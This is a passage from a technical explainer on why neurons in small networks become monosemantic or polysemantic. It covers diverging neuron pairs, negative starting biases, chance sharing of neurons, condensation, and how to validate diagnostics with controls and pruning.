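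The software is mainly for networks with at most a few thousand weights, because the Hessian quickly becomes too large. That rules out the full decoder, but not a scaled-down version of it.

### Pairs of neurons that never settle

Some neurons' weights never settle at finite values. Maleknia and Sato showed that, in the small networks they studied, gradient descent with small enough steps either converges to a critical point or increases the weights without limit. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found that unlimited growth is common in small networks with smooth activation functions. When it happens, the incoming weights of at least two neurons become increasingly similar while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions.

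Suppose two neurons have incoming weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and outgoing weights of 5 and −5. They use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. For an input of 1, their combined output is 0.7309. If we change the incoming weights to 1.01 and 0.99 and the outgoing weights to 50 and −50, the combined output is 0.7311. The outgoing weights are ten times as large, but the output has hardly changed.

The pair approximates a derivative. If σ is the activation function, w is the average of the incoming weights, and the outgoing weights grow as the incoming weights come together, then the pair's output approaches

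c·σ(w·x) + (d·x)·σ′(w·x)

where c is the sum of the outgoing weights and d is a fixed direction. The second term is a linear function that σ′ switches on and off, which a single neuron cannot compute. The network can keep improving its approximation by increasing the outgoing weights, but the gains soon become tiny. Each time the outgoing weights double, the slope of the loss falls by a factor of about eight.

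To identify these pairs, Martinelli and colleagues required the following:

- The length of the list of all the network's weights and biases is above 1,000.
- The cosine similarity between the two neurons' incoming weights is above 0.999.
- More than 90% of the size of each training update is in directions that belong to the pair.

They trained 4,420 small networks from random starting points and found such pairs in every type of dataset. The networks with these pairs had final losses similar to those of networks at ordinary minima, so you could not detect the pairs from the loss.

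We should include the biases when we compare incoming weights. Otherwise, two clean decoder neurons for the same feature could look like a growing pair, even though their thresholds are far apart.

In ordinary training, the outgoing weights often stop growing early, and the pair appears to have settled. As the incoming weights come together, the loss curves more sharply in another direction. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a larger learning rate stops the pair sooner. Martinelli and colleagues calculated that the smallest distance the incoming weights can reach is proportional to √η. If we resume training with a learning rate 100 times smaller, the outgoing weights should therefore be able to grow about ten times larger. A neuron at an ordinary minimum would stay where it is. Weight decay can also stop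 the growth, in which case lowering the learning rate may have no effect.

In networks without biases, 10% to 30% of the runs ended with pairs of neurons that had exactly the same incoming weights. These neurons had settled, although one neuron could have replaced both. Adding biases almost eliminated these pairs.

Most of this evidence comes from smooth activation functions. With ReLU and a fixed training set, the loss has sharp creases, and training can get stuck on one even though the gradient isn't zero. The creases disappear as the dataset grows, and Martinelli and colleagues constructed a ReLU example with unlimited data in which a growing pair does form. The decoder's training data is also effectively unlimited, so its neurons are worth checking for growing pairs.

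## Tracing why some neurons end clean and others do not

Two decoders with the same architecture, the same data and nearly the same loss can end up with very different numbers of clean neurons, so the difference must come from their training. We can look for the cause by changing one setting at a time and counting the clean neurons, as Jermyn and colleagues did in 2022. Other researchers have followed neurons from their random starting weights, mostly in simpler networks where they could prove what happens.

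### Learning rates and starting biases

In decoders whose biases started near zero, higher learning rates were associated with more monosemantic neurons and more negative biases. Jermyn and colleagues describe the final losses as the same, although they write in one graph's caption that the losses were slightly lower at higher rates. The cleaner decoders were therefore at most slightly better at the task.

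The learning rate changed both the biases and the number of clean neurons, so we can't tell from this experiment whether negative biases help neurons become clean. The researchers therefore changed the biases directly, starting them at about −1 and applying weight decay to them alone, which pulled them slowly back towards zero. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the decoders could settle at minima of the ordinary loss. Every learning rate they tried gave a highly monosemantic decoder, including low rates that had previously given many polysemantic neurons.

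This intervention combines a negative starting bias with decay. In another set of runs, the researchers varied only the starting bias, at each of five feature frequencies ε from 1/16 to 1/256. Starting biases below about −√ε (−0.125 for ε = 1/64) made 30% to 50% of the neurons monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. Above that value, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly.

The boundary makes sense because √ε is roughly the size of a neuron's weighted input when training begins. With 512 features and 64 inputs, a closer estimate is 1.6 times √ε, or 0.2 for ε = 1/64. A bias far below −√ε keeps a neuron inactive on nearly all inputs, whereas a bias of zero lets it fire on about half of them.

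### What a silent start changes

A strongly negative start probably works as follows:

1. At a bias of −1, hardly any input activates a neuron, so it gets no gradient and keeps its random weights.
2. Decay moves the bias towards zero. The weights stay the same, so the neuron's firing threshold falls.
3. The first inputs to activate the neuron are those whose features happen to match its random weights well and are present at high strength.
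4. Only these inputs contribute to the gradient. The neuron's weights turn towards the features that are most common among them, and it responds to those features more strongly.
5. Once a neuron detects a feature, the error for that feature falls, so other neurons receive a weaker signal to learn it.

Jermyn and colleagues describe the first two steps and the return of the gradient. The rest fits their results, but they didn't follow individual neurons to check it.

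We can estimate how much the threshold matters before a neuron has learned anything. Suppose its random weight vector has length 1 and ε is 1/64. The best-matching of the 512 features typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.38 with the weights. The table gives rough values.

| Bias | Inputs that activate the neuron | Share of those inputs with the best-matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
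| −0.2 | 15% | 5% |
| −0.4 | 3% | 10% |
| −0.6 | 0.4% | 15% |

Only 1.6% of all inputs contain this feature, so at a bias of −0.6 it is almost ten times as common among the inputs that train the neuron. At a bias of zero, the neuron learns from the average of half of all inputs, and no feature stands out much.

For the same reason, the exact starting bias hardly matters for ReLU. Biases that start at −1 and −0.5 both rise through the useful range, but a bias that starts at −0.05 is already above it.

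The bias decay also has to be slow. Monosemanticity was highest at a feature frequency of about 1/32. When features were rarer, the decoders learned more slowly, and the biases had decayed much of the way to zero before the loss began to fall. Slower decay produced more clean neurons at these low frequencies but required longer runs.

The decay must apply only to the biases, because if weights and biases shrink at the same rate, the threshold −b/(w·p_j) doesn't change and a silent neuron stays silent. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, where a neuron that is silent on every training input shrinks exponentially without changing direction.

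Without decay, the neuron is also stuck. Liu (2026), in *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron*, trained one neuron to reproduce max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. The incoming weight started at 1, so a bias below −1 made the neuron inactive for every input. The loss stayed at about 0.1, the lowest a constant output can achieve.

Liu also found that a high learning rate can kill a neuron that starts out active. With a suitable starting bias, the neuron learned the target at a learning rate of 0.2 but died at 0.4. This could explain the unused neurons in the decoder with the highest learning rate, though nobody seems to have checked. A higher learning rate may therefore produce both more clean neurons and more dead ones.

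A theorem in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) also links a neuron's usefulness to its random starting bias. The proof considers a network whose input has m separate blocks, and relies on neurons that start with a bias in a narrow range (about 6% of them for m = 10) and also receive a suitable pattern of random noise. The network needs enough neurons for some to meet both conditions by chance. But the hidden neurons in this proof get only one noisy update, and a useful neuron counts how many of a set of input properties are present, so it isn't clean in our sense.

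### Width, crowding and penalties on activity

Adding neurons lowered the decoder's loss until there were more neurons than features. After that, extra neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues compared decoders of each width with and without a negative start:

| Number of neurons | Effect of the negative start on the loss |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
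| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher loss |
| More than 512 | Lower loss |

The negative start produced more monosemantic neurons overall, including in layers with fewer neurons than features. It raised the loss slightly at 256 and 384 neurons in the researchers' comparison, although they write that it did not raise the loss even in such narrow layers.

They tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for a decoder having too few neurons. This fits the losses in the table, but it can't explain why the decoders with 1,024 neurons that started with zero biases ended up with many polysemantic neurons, since they had two neurons for every feature. In those decoders, how training progressed must have mattered.

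Wide layers also take a lot of computation to run. The researchers tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but that raised the loss so much that an ordinary, narrower layer did better with the same amount of computation.

Too many features in each sample make clean neurons rare, whatever the starting bias. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall when a sample contained about 16 features on average, a quarter of the 64 input dimensions. At about 128 features per sample, almost none were left. As features became more common, polysemantic neurons gradually grew in number and strength while monosemantic ones faded.

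The theory of compressed sensing, which deals with recovering long lists from short summaries, explains why the change happens in this range. To recover a list of N features exactly when each is present with probability ε, the number of inputs must be at least proportional to

Nε·log(1/ε)

With 64 inputs and 512 features, the decoder can recover the features exactly only up to about Nε = 64. Above that, it can only approximate them, and a different solution gives the lowest error.

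Jermyn and colleagues also compared the negative start with L1 regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the neurons' total activity. The best L1 run had about as many monosemantic neurons as the negative-start run, but a higher loss. A weak penalty left more polysemantic neurons, and a strong one made the reconstruction worse.

An L1 penalty changes the loss, so it may produce cleaner neurons simply by making them the better solution. A negative start leaves the loss unchanged, so if it produces cleaner neurons, training must have reached a different solution to the same problem.

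### Where the method is less reliable

The researchers tried the negative start on two other tasks. In one, the network received a random projection of the features and had to output a different random projection of them. The negative start gave roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates, much as it did in the decoder.

Recovering absolute values was harder. With 2,048 neurons and a starting bias of −1, several networks still ended up largely polysemantic. The networks also needed either a high learning rate or slow decay. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases leave the useful range too early. The success of slower decay supports this.

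Cleaner networks also had lower losses on this task, whereas in the decoder the losses were almost the same. So we can't assume that clean and mixed solutions are always equally good. In a new task, comparing the losses of clean and mixed networks would show whether training is reaching different but equally good solutions or sometimes getting stuck at a worse one.

The researchers also tried penalizing biases for moving away from a negative value, instead of only starting them there. In preliminary runs, this made networks more monosemantic than starting the biases at zero did. The method should depend less on timing because the penalty lasts throughout training, but they hadn't worked out how strong the penalty should be.

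### Are clean and mixed solutions in separate basins?

A basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that their clean and mixed decoders lie in separate basins. They argue that if a path of equal loss connected the two, the randomness of training would have moved the network along it, and the number of clean neurons would have kept changing after the loss levelled off. It didn't, except in the widest layers and in decoders with rare features.

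This evidence is indirect. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, which would have stopped any drift, and a connecting path could exist even if training does not tend to follow it.

Readers of the paper proposed a more direct test:

1. Take a clean decoder A and a mixed decoder B of the same width.
2. Reorder the neurons of B to match those of A as closely as possible. The order of neurons has no effect on the output, so two equivalent networks can look far apart until we do this.
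3. Mix all the weights and biases in steps, using (1 − s)·A + s·B for values of s from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the loss at each step.

If the loss stays low along the straight line between the two decoders, they are in the same basin. If it rises in the middle, a curved low-loss path could still connect them. The researchers hadn't run this test. They worried that the method of matching neurons might be sensitive to the optimizer and learning rate, and suggested a penalty that pulls one solution towards the other. The penalty strength needed to make the network cross over would show how separate the two solutions are. No later study seems to have run either test on these decoders.

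Whatever the result at 1,024 neurons, the separation can't hold in much wider layers. Suppose we place all the neurons of A and B side by side in a layer with 2,048 neurons, then multiply A's outgoing weights by 1 − s and B's by s. The output is then a mixture of the two decoders' outputs in the same proportions. Because squared error is convex, the mixture's loss is never higher than that of the worse decoder. Raising s from 0 to 1 takes the layer from using only A's neurons to using only B's. A path without a barrier therefore connects the two solutions once there are enough spare neurons, though gradient descent might never find it.

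### Sharing a neuron by chance

Networks with plenty of neurons and no biases can also develop polysemantic neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues trace some of these neurons to chance. The random starting weights may happen to connect two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections.

*Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), a preliminary report on this work, describes a small network with n features and at least as many hidden neurons, m. Each input is a single feature at full strength, which the network is trained to reproduce. The same weights W lead into and out of the hidden layer, and an L1 penalty of strength λ applies to the hidden activations. The only ReLU is at the output, so a hidden neuron's activation can be negative.

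Let W_i be the list of weights from feature i to the m neurons, and W_ik its weight to neuron k. Apart from constant factors, training changes this weight at the rate

(1 − ‖W_i‖²)·W_ik − Σ_{j≠i} max(0, W_i·W_j)·W_jk − λ·sign(W_ik)

The first term grows the weights until W_i has length 1, the length needed for correct reconstruction. The second reduces interference between features, and the third is the L1 penalty.

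If we ignore interference, a weight grows only if its size is above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²), where W_i is the vector of feature i's weights. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 to three neurons, and λ is 0.05. The squared length of W_i is 0.75, so the cut-off is 0.2. The two larger weights grow and the smallest shrinks. This growth brings the length closer to 1, which raises the cut-off. By the time the squared length reaches 0.92, the cut-off is 0.625 and the second weight, now about 0.54, is shrinking too. Eventually only one neuron represents the feature, after a time proportional to 1/λ.

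The neuron with the largest starting weight for a feature usually ends up representing it, so we can predict how often features share a neuron. With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m probability of ending up on the same one. Since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, we should expect about n²/(2m) pairs to share a neuron.

What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights:

- If the signs are the same, each feature activates the other's output. Interference then pushes both weights down, and at least one of the features loses the neuron.
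- If the signs are opposite, each feature makes the other's output negative, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. Sharing causes no error, so both features keep the neuron.

About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and four in a layer of 4,096. We would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one for 256 features.

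For a decoder with 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the formula gives 64, close to the 65 polysemantic neurons in the decoders with negative starting biases. The match is a coincidence, because the 65 neurons supply the linear correction, and their number depends on the number of inputs.

The monosemanticity score r doesn't count negative responses, so these neurons would score as clean unless we first took the absolute values of the responses.

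Chance sharing may be less common in more realistic networks. In this setup, two features never occur together, so sharing a neuron does no harm. If both could be present, their opposite contributions would cancel and the network would miss both. One reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features appeared independently, and the researchers agreed that this needed testing. Hidden ReLUs would also block this form of sharing, because they remove negative responses. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can cause chance sharing too. Shi and colleagues say the evidence establishes the mechanism in simplified settings.

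The role of L1 is consistent with the decoder results, in which a stronger L1 penalty gave cleaner neurons. Without the penalty, this small network would spread every feature over many neurons, because its hidden layer has no ReLU. The penalty removes most of this mixing by assigning each feature to one neuron, but it can still assign two features to the same neuron.

The researchers propose a way to separate such a pair, which could also show whether a polysemantic neuron arose by chance:

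1. Copy the neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that the network's output stays the same.
2. Add a little noise to their incoming weights.
3. Continue training and see whether each copy takes one of the features.

They hadn't tried splitting neurons and adding noise to the copies, but there is some reason to expect it to work. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes how splitting a neuron at a critical point gives a wider network that is also at a critical point, though a minimum can become a saddle. The noise would then let training move away from the saddle. If the point is still a minimum, the copies may stay together.

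### Turning before growing

When all the weights start very small, neurons settle on a direction early, before the loss falls. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, showed why for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and one output. Their proof assumes infinitely small starting weights and training steps, and gradients computed on the whole training set.

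For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, gradient descent gives

dw/dt = v·d and dv/dt = w·d

where d is the sum of the training inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by its error (the target minus the output, for squared error). Biases count as weights from an extra input that is always 1.

While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so the errors hardly change. The vector d therefore stays the same as long as the same inputs activate the neuron. The vector w turns towards d if v is positive and away from d if v is negative.

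Suppose w starts at right angles to d with a length of 0.001, v is also 0.001, and the set of active inputs doesn't change. At time 3/‖d‖, w is within 6° of d, but its length is still only 0.01. It doesn't reach a length of 1 until about 7.6/‖d‖, so most of its growth happens after it has nearly aligned with d.

This also means that, in general, neurons become important in order of decreasing ‖d‖. If a second neuron has the same start but its d is half as long, its length is only about 0.02 when the first neuron's length reaches 1. A more common feature contributes to more of the inputs in the sum, so we expect neurons to learn it sooner. This agrees with what happens in the decoder, where clean neurons for rare features appear late.

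Maennel and colleagues proved that the finished network can compute only one of a finite number of functions, which depend on the training data but not on the number of neurons. They illustrated this by fitting five points with a large network, such as one with 200 hidden neurons. Small starting weights usually gave straight lines between the points, while larger ones gave a more complicated curve.

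Early alignment can also keep the network from fitting the data. If all the inputs are within distance 1 of the origin and all the targets are positive, then in the limit of infinitely small starting weights, every neuron aligns with the same direction. The network can then do no more than a single neuron could, which usually isn't enough. Small but finite starting weights can avoid this, because some neurons remain in other directions and can grow later.

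*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) extended the analysis to more general datasets, for both regression and classification. According to Xu, Zhang and Zhou, the paper also gives an example where early alignment prevents good final convergence in networks where each neuron's outgoing weight starts at least as large as the length of its incoming weight vector.

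An aligned neuron isn't necessarily clean. Its direction comes from d, which adds up all the inputs that activate the neuron. If those inputs contain many different features, d is a mixture, and several neurons can align perfectly with the same mixture. A negative starting bias leaves fewer inputs in the sum, which may be why it helps in the decoder. But the theorem doesn't cover the decoder, because the decoder's weights don't start small and it has 512 outputs.

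### Groups of neurons with the same direction

Condensation is the tendency of neurons in a layer to form groups with similar outputs. In a ReLU network, one neuron can replace all those with the same incoming direction, biases included, without changing the output. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that the number of groups usually rises during training. For example, they trained 100 ReLU neurons with tiny starting weights on a target made of four ReLU functions. The neurons first gathered around a few directions, and more directions appeared as the fit improved.

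Whether condensation happens depends on how the starting weights shrink as the layer gets wider. Suppose a layer has m neurons and the starting weights in both layers have a typical size of m^(−g). In the limit of infinite width, and without weight decay, the incoming weights barely change relative to their starting size if g is below 1/2. If g is above 1/2, they change by many times their starting size, and condensation appears. Common software defaults set g to 1/2, which is the boundary between the two cases. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can produce condensation without small starting weights.

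Xu, Lin and colleagues showed in October 2026 that weight decay can have a similar effect even when the weights start large. The order of events is then different from early alignment. In their main experiment, 200 ReLU neurons learned a function of one variable from four training points:

- By epoch 447, the network fitted the points closely, but the neurons' directions were still scattered.
- The neurons' contributions then shrank until about epoch 16,000, and their directions began to draw together.
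- By epoch 80,000, the active neurons had formed tight groups, and the function was close to the target.

Weight decay doesn't turn a neuron directly, because it shrinks the weights and the bias in proportion. It acts through the small error that it leaves in the outputs. With a single training point and a target of y, this error is approximately

−λy/(K + λ)

where λ is the strength of the decay and K measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. When K is 100λ, the output is about 1% too small. As the weights shrink, K falls, and at 10λ the output is about 9% too small. The larger error gives a stronger gradient, which pulls the neurons towards particular directions.

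The proof that neurons then converge to a shared direction assumes that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, that the neurons stay active on the same training points, and that the direction attracting them moves slowly. The mathematical analysis covers only one-dimensional inputs, so it does not show what happens with hundreds of overlapping features.

Even a tight group of neurons may not represent a feature of the task. Xu, Lin and colleagues don't prove that the shared directions match those of the target function, and in some of their other experiments the neurons gathered around more directions than the target contained. To tell whether a group is clean, we still have to compare its direction with the known features.

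## Checking a diagnostic with controls and interventions

The sign of a neuron's bias is easier to obtain than the monosemanticity score r, so using the sign alone would be convenient in networks whose features we don't know. Before relying on it, we can test it on networks with known features and count how often it is wrong.

### A two-by-two table

Suppose we classify a neuron as clean whenever its bias is negative. In a constructed decoder with 513 clean neurons, 65 neurons that supply the linear correction, and 446 silent neurons with strongly negative biases, this rule would mislabel all the silent neurons as clean.

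| | Clean (r above 0.999) | Not clean |
|---|---|---|
| Negative bias | 513 | 446 |
| Positive bias | 0 | 65 |

This rule accepts every clean neuron, so its miss rate is 0%. But it also accepts 446 of the 511 other neurons, a false-alarm rate of 87%. We need both rates, because a rule that accepted every neuron would also have a miss rate of 0%. We can't tell from the overall accuracy of 56% which kind of error is common.

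All the errors in the table are silent neurons, so we could remove them by also requiring a neuron to fire at least once on 10,000 ordinary inputs. The rule would still make some errors on a real decoder, which also has nearly clean neurons and neurons with small biases whose role is unknown.

The known answer shouldn't depend on the measurement we are testing. Since r includes the effect of the bias, some agreement between the known answer and the measurement is guaranteed. A fairer check, which depends only on the weights, is to compare a neuron's weights with the feature columns and measure how much better the closest column matches than the next closest.

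### When clean neurons are rare

A rule can have the same error rates in two networks and be much less useful in one of them. In another constructed example, a cut-off accepts 90% of clean neurons and 10% of the others. The table shows the results of applying it to 1,000 neurons in each of two layers.

| | 50% of neurons clean | 5% of neurons clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neurons accepted | 450 | 45 |
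| Clean neurons missed | 50 | 5 |
| Other neurons accepted | 50 | 95 |
| Other neurons rejected | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of accepted neurons that are clean | 90% | 32% |

In the layer where 5% of neurons are clean, the diagnostic is still 90% accurate, but two out of three neurons it accepts are false alarms. Rejecting every neuron would be 95% accurate.

If π is the share of neurons that are clean, s the share of clean neurons that the rule accepts, and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of accepted neurons that are clean is

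πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

To bring this share back up to 90% when π is 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

A layer can easily have a base rate of 5%, for example if it has 10,240 neurons and one clean neuron for each of 512 features. Someone who tested a rule on a decoder with 1,024 neurons, about half of them clean, and then used it on this wider layer would get many more false alarms than expected. The formula corrects for the change in π, but it assumes that s and f stay the same, and they may not if the wider layer has more silent neurons.

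### Testing the cut-off on other seeds

A cut-off usually has lower error rates on the networks we used to choose it than on new ones. We should therefore choose it on networks trained from some random seeds, fix it, and report its error rates on networks trained from other seeds. We should split the data by network, not by neuron, because the neurons in one network share a training history. We can learn little about how much the error rates vary between networks from a thousand neurons in a single network.

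Mehendale and Chopra defined a measure of timing on 15 transformers and then applied it to 15 new ones. The measure finds when the effective rank of a weight matrix falls most steeply. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the matrix's weight. In the original networks that generalized, this fall came an average of 964 steps after accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%. In the new networks it came 850 steps after, so the result did not depend on the seeds used to define the measure.

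### Networks that should fail the test

A negative control is a network that cannot have learned the features, measured the same way as the other networks. An untrained decoder with biases of −1 is a sufficient negative control for the bias-sign rule, because the rule would classify all 1,024 of the decoder's neurons as clean.

Mehendale and Chopra used negative controls to test the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which measures how periodic weights are. Average IPR rises before a network generalizes on modular addition, so it might serve as an early warning of generalization. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of IPR over a baseline window at the start of training, and set an alarm to trigger when IPR later rose more than three standard deviations above that mean.

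The diagnostic was tested on 15 networks with one hidden layer and 14 transformers, all of which generalized. The controls were five networks trained on shuffled labels and seven transformers that memorized their training pairs but did not generalize within 25,000 steps. The table also includes an alarm based on the length of the gradient.

| Measurement | Baseline window (steps) | Alarms before generalization | Alarms in controls | Median warning time (steps) |
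|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR, one hidden layer | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| IPR, transformer | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
| Gradient, one hidden layer | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
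| | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

IPR rose early in every network that generalized, but comparison with the controls showed that it also rose in every network that didn't, so its rise alone did not predict generalization. In the networks with one hidden layer, the IPR alarm nearly always went off as soon as the baseline window ended, so the warning time depended on the length of the window.

This result refutes the idea that a rise in IPR predicts that a network will soon generalize. IPR is still useful for describing a neuron's weights, since a two-sided IPR near 0.5 means they are close to a single wave. The controls may not have become as periodic as the networks that generalized, because even a small increase in IPR can trigger the alarm.

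The shuffled-label controls are stronger than the seven transformers trained on correct labels, because shuffled labels contain no rule to learn. The seven transformers' final accuracy on unseen pairs ranged from 1.8% to 13.2%, compared with about 1% for guessing, so some had probably begun to learn the rule and might have generalized with more training.

Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measurement, window and threshold on these networks, and only the gradient alarm with a 5,000-step window worked perfectly. If 63 useless, independent alarms each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 96% chance that at least one passed. The researchers call the result exploratory. Even if they had tried only this combination, zero false alarms in five networks would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

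A comparison with random numbers can't replace a trained control. In the transformers that generalized, the overlap between the directions that the attention layer wrote to and those that the neurons read from was 0.92, on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and random ones scored 0.25. The overlap was between 0.84 and 0.95 in transformers that did not generalize, so a high score did not show that a transformer had learned a mechanism for generalizing.

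Sometimes a measurement changes in the controls too, but by a different amount. From step 4,000 onwards, the effective rank of the neurons' input weights fell by about 60% in transformers that generalized and by 15% to 23% in those that didn't. Because the rank fell in both groups, only the size of the fall is informative here.

### Pruning neurons by their IPR

Controls can show that a measurement is specific to networks that learned the task, but they can't show that those networks use the neurons the measurement picks out. We have to change the network and see what happens to test that, as Doshi and colleagues did in 2023 by removing neurons in order of IPR.

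The researchers used the network described earlier, which had 500 squaring neurons and IPR scores that formed a high group and a low group. It had trained on half of the pairs for p = 97, with 35% of the training labels wrong. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, including the wrong labels, and on the unseen pairs. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time, in two different orders.

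| Order of removal | Training pairs with wrong labels | Training pairs with correct labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR first | Accuracy falls steadily | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
| Highest IPR first | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

When the low-IPR neurons were gone, overall training accuracy levelled off at about 65%, the share of labels that were correct.

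Either experiment alone would be less convincing. If removing the low-IPR neurons damaged only the memorized labels, those labels might simply be more fragile than the general rule, so that removing any neurons would damage them first. But removing the high-IPR neurons damaged the general rule while the memorized labels survived, which rules out this explanation and shows that the two groups of neurons do different jobs.

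The experiment tests groups of neurons, so it doesn't show that any one high-IPR neuron is essential. Doshi and colleagues emphasize that the periodic neurons compute the answer together, and a layer of 500 neurons can have several periodic neurons for each frequency.

Manning-Coe and colleagues pruned individual weights instead of neurons in 2025. They ranked the weights in each layer by size, removed the smallest fraction q, and measured accuracy on unseen pairs. If A is the area under the curve of accuracy against q, their measure of compressibility is

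c = 1/(1 − A)

A network that stayed at 100% accuracy until it had lost 95% of its weights and then dropped to zero would have c = 20. Networks with similar average IPR differed widely on this measure, so average IPR doesn't predict how many weights a network can lose. With batches of 64 pairs, networks that generalized without a long delay could be much more compressible than those that grokked. This highly compressible range disappeared with batches of 200.

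### Are selective neurons more important?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more to an image classifier's output. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the increase in loss on test images. A unit was a single neuron in the simplest network and a whole filter in the others. They then computed the rank correlation between this increase and the unit's class selectivity index.

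- For a network with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. Removing many highly selective units had little effect.
- For an 11-layer network trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.
- For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more damaging than removing unselective ones.

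The negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it could partly come from pooling layers. Selectivity increases with depth, and removing units from early layers does more damage, so the pooled correlation could be negative even with no relationship within any layer. When the researchers examined each layer separately, they found the negative relationship mainly in the early layers and none in the later ones.

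The value that replaces the removed activity also matters. On CIFAR-10, setting units to their average value damaged accuracy more than setting them to zero. In a sparse feature decoder, the better choice depends on the neuron. A clean neuron is inactive on most inputs, so zero is a natural replacement. A linear-correction neuron always has a large output, and the constant part of that output cancels against the constant parts of its neighbours' outputs. Setting it to zero would break this cancellation and shift the decoder's outputs on every input, while setting it to its average would remove only the part of its output that varies with the features.

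Leavitt and Morcos pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing a unit from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, because the rest of the network developed with that unit in place. They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding −α times the average selectivity index to the loss, so that a negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

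| Change in selectivity | Network and dataset | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Up to more than 2% higher |
| Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | None |
| Reduced by a factor of about 20 | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2% lower |
| Increased | All networks tested | Significantly lower |

The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, much as the 45-degree rotation moved features off the neurons' axes. The researchers checked this by looking for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These had become less selective too, so the penalty had reduced selectivity more generally.

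These experiments show that an image classifier can work well without class-selective units, but not that a network with such units makes no use of them. Their importance may also depend on the stage of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they are important for learning in the first epochs. The effect of selectivity also depends on what we measure. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up study in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruptions of the images but less robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors.

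These results do not apply directly to monosemantic neurons, because a clean neuron's feature may occur in many classes. In the decoder, every feature is also one of the outputs, so a clean neuron is much more likely to matter.

### When other neurons hide the damage

Removing a neuron may have little effect because another neuron does the same job. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the output for the correct answer, while the highest output for a wrong answer is 0.8. The margin is the correct answer's output minus the highest output for a wrong answer.

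| Neurons left | Output for the correct answer | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1.2 | Correct |
| One | 1 | 0.2 | Correct |
| Neither | 0 | −0.8 | Wrong |

Removing both neurons together shows that the network depends on them. Removing them one at a time does not change accuracy, so from that test alone we might wrongly conclude that neither is used.

Removing a neuron from a network with one hidden layer doesn't change the activations of the other hidden neurons, because they receive only the input. Any protection against the loss comes from redundancy that already existed. In a deeper network, neurons in later layers receive a changed input and may respond differently. Further training lets other neurons take over the lost function, so we should measure the damage before any retraining.

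Dropout can make units redundant. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on random labels, using dropout to switch off 10%, 20% or 30% of the units at random. The trained networks lost little training accuracy until the researchers had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster than in networks trained on correct labels. A test that removed only a few units would have missed this difference.

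Removing units in groups can change whether selective units appear to matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites experiments by Amjad and colleagues, who found no benefit of selectivity when they removed single units but found one when they removed many. The two results are compatible if other units can often substitute for a selective one.

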